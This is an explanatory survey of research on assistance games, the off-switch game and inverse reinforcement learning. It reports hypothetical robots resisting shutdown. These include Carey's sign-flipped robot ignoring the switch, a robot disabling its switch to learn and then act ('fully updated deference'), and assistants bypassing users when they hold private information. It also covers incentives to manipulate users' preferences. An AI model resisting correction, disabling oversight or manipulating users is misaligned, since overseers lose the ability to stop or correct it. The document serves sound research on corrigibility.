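Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case in which a programming error completely hides a risk from a robot. The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is the human's reward parameter and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, however, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. This robot takes the risky option whatever the human orders. If the designers add an off switch that yields 0, the robot ignores the switch too, because it expects at least 2 from carrying on. The −50 outcome happens in 5 percent of games, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all games, while the most that anyone can win in a game is 2.

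The faulty robot learns something about θ from the human's order to stop, but it would not want to stop at any value of θ. The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs about her reward are correct.

Carey's alternative is to program the robot to obey the shutdown command directly. In his game this restores an average gain of 0.9, as long as the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the command works, which it will do if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly matches what it would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make it do so. Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, attached to a robot that has some incentive to keep it. He thinks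 such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework, though he does not provide one.

Any design can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, and an off switch exists for those occasions, so it should not depend on the rest of the program being correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the robot's freedom to disobey is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey did. It can be both, because disobedience helps when the robot's model is right but hurts otherwise, and the robot may be unable to tell whether its model is right.

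*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should. The robot must have learned the hidden facts that determine what is good for the human, it must know everything she observes, it must be able to shut itself down, and she must never ask it to stop when continuing would be better. When these conditions hold, the robot already knows when to stop, so the switch adds little. Other researchers look for a solution that does not involve uncertainty about preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter running time.

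### Learning first and acting later

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the human's utility, U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

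In the first worked example, waiting for a human who is right 90 percent of the time yields 13 × 0.9 − 6 = 5.7. A robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would get 7, so it does better to block the switch, study her, and then act on what it learns. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start. The human loses nothing if the robot learns her true preferences, but if it learns the wrong ones, she can no longer stop it.

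Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. People try to shut it down, arguing that it might get the color wrong. The AI asks for their favorite color, is told red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky.

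Russell answered that such an AI would have to start out giving zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one of a few colors. A machine with broad initial beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as another action the robot could propose. If the human might object to this, perhaps because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot will wait for her decision. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. He added that a machine with a slightly wrong goal that still gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had would probably serve them far better than their own efforts.

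Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops listening once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the goals that remain possible. He believes that any rule for learning preferences that anyone can state today would end up far from what people value. If someone did find the right rule, people could safely leave the machine in charge, but it still would not let them switch it off.

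Alexander thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky has the better argument on the narrower question of the switch. Russell's claim that the robot would ask before observing relies on the theorem that assumes a rational human, and with a human who is right 90 percent of the time, the robot may gain by not asking. Uncertainty also gives it no reason to let people repair a flaw in how it learns. But Yudkowsky didn't prove that every known rule would lead to disaster, and if the robot's initial beliefs include the truth and it interprets people correctly, losing the ability to switch it off matters much less.

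### When asking has a cost

The theorem also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this assumption and two others, that the game is played only once and that the human is rational. It shows that small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that is no longer corrigible, meaning that it doesn't let people correct it or switch it off.

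In the worked example with a rational human, waiting is worth 6 more than acting when the chance of harm is 0.3, so the robot will ask even if asking causes considerable inconvenience. When the chance is 0.01, waiting is worth only 0.2 more, and a slight annoyance to the user outweighs it. The robot acts without asking only when it expects acting to do less harm than asking would. Freedman and Gleave suggest that nearly corrigible behavior may still protect people from the worst outcomes, and that it may be better to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree. This is plausible for a robot that estimates harm well, but nearly corrigible behavior would not protect people from Carey's faulty robot, which expects no harm at all.

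### When the human and the robot know different things

All the failures so far involve a human who errs, a robot with wrong beliefs, another source of information or a cost of asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), again including Russell, removed all of these and found that a robot may still bypass the human if each knows something the other does not.

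In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Her AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
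| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and agrees on version 2.0, for +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most they can achieve without talking to each other.

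A natural remedy would be to give the human more information, but this can make the assistant wait less. In a variant of the example, there are three equally likely versions and two types of code, A and B:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, and the assistant does best to wait with either type of code. If she sees the full number, she refuses on 1.0, where type B would be disastrous, and agrees on 1.1, where type B works well. The extra information improves her decisions about type B but worsens them about type A, for which refusing on 1.0 and agreeing on 1.1 are both wrong. Waiting with type A now yields (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while running it without asking yields (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. So the assistant stops asking about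 type A, and the overall average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never does if it is allowed one extra message. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always waiting. The same is true if she already knows everything it knows, even when neither of them knows the whole situation.

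Bypassing the human raises the payoff in these games, but Garber and colleagues say this can still be a problem. The payoff may not capture everything she wants, so a policy that maximizes it may not be good for her. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. But the result depends on the AI knowing things its user does not, which is likely to be common with capable AIs.

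### Steering without a switch

In their July 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also promise corrigibility, but in a different sense. Their block-building game has no off switch. They call a robot corrigible if the human can always steer it to the goal she wants, whatever it believed at the start. In the games they cover, each goal has its own action that reveals it without any loss to the pair. The pair then does as well as if the robot had known her goal from the start, and the robot's strategy is about as easy to compute as if it had.

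The guarantee holds only if the human is perfectly rational and chooses her actions with the robot's response in mind. The robot must also start with a nonzero probability for the right goal, however low. If the goal she wants is missing from its list, the robot will interpret her action as a sign of some other goal, and she will have no way within the game to stop it.

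## Can behavior reveal what people value?

Assistance games and the off-switch game both rely on a robot that can tell what people want from what they do. Even if a person is perfectly rational, the robot can learn only part of what she wants from her behavior.

Suppose someone who can choose tea or coffee always chooses tea. Her choices fit many reward functions, such as 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, 100 for tea and −100 for coffee, or 0 for both.

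In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell dealt with this problem by a rule of thumb. Among the reward functions that fit, they chose the one under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions: a cap, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit, and a penalty λ on the total size of the rewards, which favors reward functions with few nonzero entries. With a cap of 1, the rule gives tea a reward t and coffee a reward c that maximize

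(t − c) − λ(|t| + |c|).

If λ is below 1, the answer is t = 1 and c = −1, so the program infers that she loves tea and detests coffee. If λ is above 1, both rewards are 0 again. The penalty is more useful in larger problems, but it reflects which reward functions the programmers prefer, not anything they observed about her.

More varied choices narrow the range, for example if she will walk five minutes for tea but not ten. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of human behavior. This ambiguity does no harm if the machine uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it watched the person, but they found no such guarantee for environments where actions have different effects.

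### One person and one habit

Nora sets her alarm for six every night, presses the snooze button until seven, and says at breakfast that she wishes she had got up. Most people would say that she wants to get up and fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how a machine could know this. They split any explanation of behavior into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, mistakes included. They also give the machine a large advantage by assuming that it already knows what she would do in every situation. Even so, explanations like these all fit:

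| What Nora wants | How she turns it into action | How a machine would help |
|---|---|---|
| To be up at six | Sensibly, except that when half asleep she overrates ten more minutes in bed | Put the alarm out of reach |
| Exactly what she does, including the snoozing and the regret | Perfectly | Leave her alone |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst option | Stop her from doing any of it |
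| Nothing | By reflex | It makes no difference |
| Not to be up at six | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants | Keep her in bed |

Watching a rational person in enough different environments would remove most of the ambiguity about what she values. It doesn't help with Nora, because all five explanations predict the same behavior in every environment, including her remarks at breakfast. If the machine knows nothing about her planner, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behavior.

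When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Applying the planner to the reward function yields Nora's whole policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows need only that program and a line or two more, so they are close to the shortest possible. The last row is the first with two minus signs added, so choosing the simplest explanation can't tell us whether a reward function or its negative is the right one.

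These results hold for any programming language that can express such small changes briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the first row takes a longer program than the empty explanations, because it has to specify how strong each of Nora's biases is, and such details are intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. People's judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and with the order in which questions are asked.

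The machine therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and it cannot get them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

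The assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want is easy to accept, and it rules out the last three rows. Choosing between the first two is much harder. They differ on whether the hour of snoozing is a mistake, and the right way to help Nora depends on the answer.

### What a wrong human model costs

Most IRL programs assume that people are noisily rational. Suppose a machine assumes that Nora picks the better option nine mornings out of ten and that her errors are independent from one morning to the next. It starts with even odds on whether she wants to get up. After one morning of snoozing, it puts the odds at nine to one that she prefers to stay in bed. After ten such mornings, the odds are 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. The machine therefore mistakes a lapse that happens every day for a very firm preference.

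Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared machines given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with machines that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired the machines' learning of the person's preferences far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she looks only four steps ahead and so never considers a larger one farther off. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

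Errors can be useful to a machine that models them, because they show how strong a preference is. If the tea drinker has coffee one morning in ten, and her chance of choosing tea is 1/(1 + e^(−d/β)), where d is how much more she values tea than coffee and β is the amount of noise in her choices, then d = β ln 9, or about 2.2β. A perfectly rational tea drinker would always choose tea, so her choices wouldn't reveal the size of d. The machine has to know β to put a number on d, but a wrong β doesn't change which drink it infers she prefers.

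Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalized this. A machine that assumes noisy rationality still infers a reward function with the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the person is more likely to take the best action than any worse one. If the machine must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise. A machine that assumes perfect rationality needs that assumption to be exactly right. Nora doesn't meet even the first, weaker condition, because at six in the morning she is most likely to take the wrong action.

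None of the standard models tolerates an error about the person's discount factor or the effects of her actions. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result, contrary to what they had expected. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, they cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they call very large.

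Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.9, and an action takes 900 points from her now and gives her 1,000 one step later. The later gain is worth 900 to her now, so she is indifferent. A machine that knows about the 1,000 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would infer from her indifference that the action takes 910 points from her now. That 10-point error is small beside 1,000, but large if everything else she cares about is worth a point or two. The loss and the gain that cancel out can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead the machine to seriously misjudge what she values.

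Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also show a worst case, in which, for any record of behavior in a problem with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the machine's model predicts but whose reward parameters the machine gets badly wrong. However, they have to change her behavior at exactly the actions in the record, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

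They then assume that behavior responds smoothly to rewards, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more attractive has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more attractive still will not reverse the effect. Under this condition,

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here θ̂ is the machine's estimate of the reward parameters θ. D is the average divergence between the person's behavior and the model's predictions in the situations she encounters, and c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on θ. Reducing D by improving the human model lowers the limit on the error proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the expected pattern in small grid worlds with simulated short-sighted or overconfident people, and in a game of landing a spacecraft. The ten people who played the game tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers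 moved the machine's model from near-perfect play toward a program that imitated these players, the machine's estimate of the goal improved steadily.

Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on D when the machine has the wrong discount factor, and the limit shrinks in proportion to the error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best, and in their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. This excludes large costs and returns that cancel out. Their limit can also be too loose to rule out much. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, it allows D to be as large as about 91.

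Skalse and Abate object that the single-best-fit assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. Designers also face a trade-off, because a machine that considers only a few possible reward functions is less affected by small errors but more likely to omit what the person wants. That omission made the robots in Milli and colleagues' work disobey too often.

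### Russell's replies

Russell does not assume that people are rational. In *Human Compatible* he uses the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee wanted to win, but he played some moves that guaranteed defeat because he could not calculate far enough ahead. A machine could wrongly infer from those moves that he wanted to lose, so it has to understand something about how people think before it can learn from what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell cites versions of the assistance game with imperfectly rational people and with people who don't yet know their own preferences.

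Under this reply, the machine still needs assumptions about people, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's main point, and the reply offers no way to find the right ones. One possibility is to learn them from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behavior across similar tasks, but according to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. In his 2024 talk, Russell still listed the "sub rationality" of real humans among the things researchers need to understand.

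Russell's broad definition of behavior covers speech and writing, and in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, he adds the state of the world. People have long acted on their preferences, so the way they have left things is evidence of what they want, and it is usually good not to interfere.

Such evidence helps with the ambiguity about rational people because it covers many more situations. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since their machine already knows everything Nora would say or write. Her remarks do help a machine that knows how much weight to give them. If it gives each breakfast remark the same weight as a morning of snoozing, ten remarks offset ten mornings and the odds are even again. If it gives her words slightly more weight than her actions, it concludes that she wants to get up. But how much weight to give each is part of the human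 model.

Russell's most useful reply is that a machine can help someone without complete information about her preferences. According to his essay, a robot that solves an assistance game will generally avoid changing things whose value is uncertain to it. Even with no information about someone's preferences, it can still take "empowering" actions that give her more options. A machine that is uncertain whether Nora's snoozing is a mistake could offer to move the alarm and let her decide while she is fully awake.

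This works if the machine's estimates reflect its uncertainty. It does not protect against the machine that has reached odds of 3.5 billion to one, because that machine calculates almost no gain from asking. Russell's reply therefore deals well with ambiguity, but much less well with a wrong model of human behavior that leads to confident conclusions.

### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

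According to *Can we align AI by having it learn human preferences?*, a reader's summary on LessWrong, *Human Compatible* uses "preference" in the economist's sense, to mean whatever a person would rather choose from a set of options. By that definition, Nora prefers an early start every evening and a late one every morning. Russell's fuller definition, a ranking of gambles over complete futures, avoids the contradiction because it concerns which whole life she would choose. But it works only if she has such a ranking and the ranking stays the same long enough for a machine to serve it.

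Preferences change, and a machine could help to change them. An assistant could satisfy Nora by getting her up at six, or by gradually persuading her that late rising is fine, which might be easier. The basic assistance game can't represent this choice, because θ is fixed. If designers let θ change and score the machine by what she wants at the end, it can raise its score by persuading her. If they score it by what she wanted at the start, it has an incentive to keep her from changing her mind, even when she has good reason to. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists both the philosophical question of how to decide for someone whose preferences change and the practical one of how to remove the incentive to manipulate. In 2024 Russell reported some progress in understanding the problem and remarked that politicians already manipulate people's preferences without the help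 of machines.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates someone if it steers her into situations where she acts badly by the standard of her own reward function. This test would catch an assistant that keeps its user drowsy and therefore prone to mistakes. But applying the test requires already knowing which of her acts are mistakes.

Behavior also doesn't reveal how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's, which matters when people disagree. If Ana values an open window at 1 and Ben values a closed one at 2, a machine that maximizes the total closes the window. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by ten would make the machine open it, although she would behave exactly as before. The scale of a reward function doesn't matter when the machine serves one person, but it determines who gets their way when the machine serves two who disagree. Russell lists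 this comparison between people as an open problem, along with how to treat desires to harm others or to have more than one's neighbors. He also hopes to show that many machines serving many people would not interfere with each other, but in 2024 he said that he and his colleagues had yet to formulate that theorem properly, let alone prove it.

Some options may have no ranking. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may find neither better, yet not consider them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would decide it, and for many people it would not. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if such a person has to choose anyway, she will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently each time. Developers who train language models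 on human feedback usually force this kind of choice when they ask raters which of two answers is better. A robot that mistakes incomplete preferences for irrationality could also become less willing to defer, as in the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues propose that robots allow for incomplete preferences, which would change the mathematics of assistance games but not their purpose.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to change the purpose too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values and that theories of rational choice don't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. This addresses a weakness in Russell's first principle, which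 by itself excludes no preference, however cruel. But an assistant that follows such standards still has to find out what its user wants, so it still has to interpret Nora.

### Three different claims

Much of the dispute about Russell's plan comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that behavior is evidence about preferences. Russell's third principle, that behavior is the ultimate source of information about preferences, commits him only to this claim. Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny it, but they argue that the evidence needs interpretation.

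Russell's plan as a whole also depends on the claim that a machine can assist people by combining their behavior with a good enough model of humans. AssistanceZero supports this claim for building houses in Minecraft. Nobody has shown how good the model would have to be for a machine that manages someone's health or money, and the results on discount factors suggest that a nearly correct model may not be enough.

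Behavior alone does not determine what people value if any reward function and any planner are allowed, since Nora's behavior fits both a reward function and its negative. Russell does not claim that it does, as his example of Lee Sedol shows, although this is the claim people most often attribute to him.
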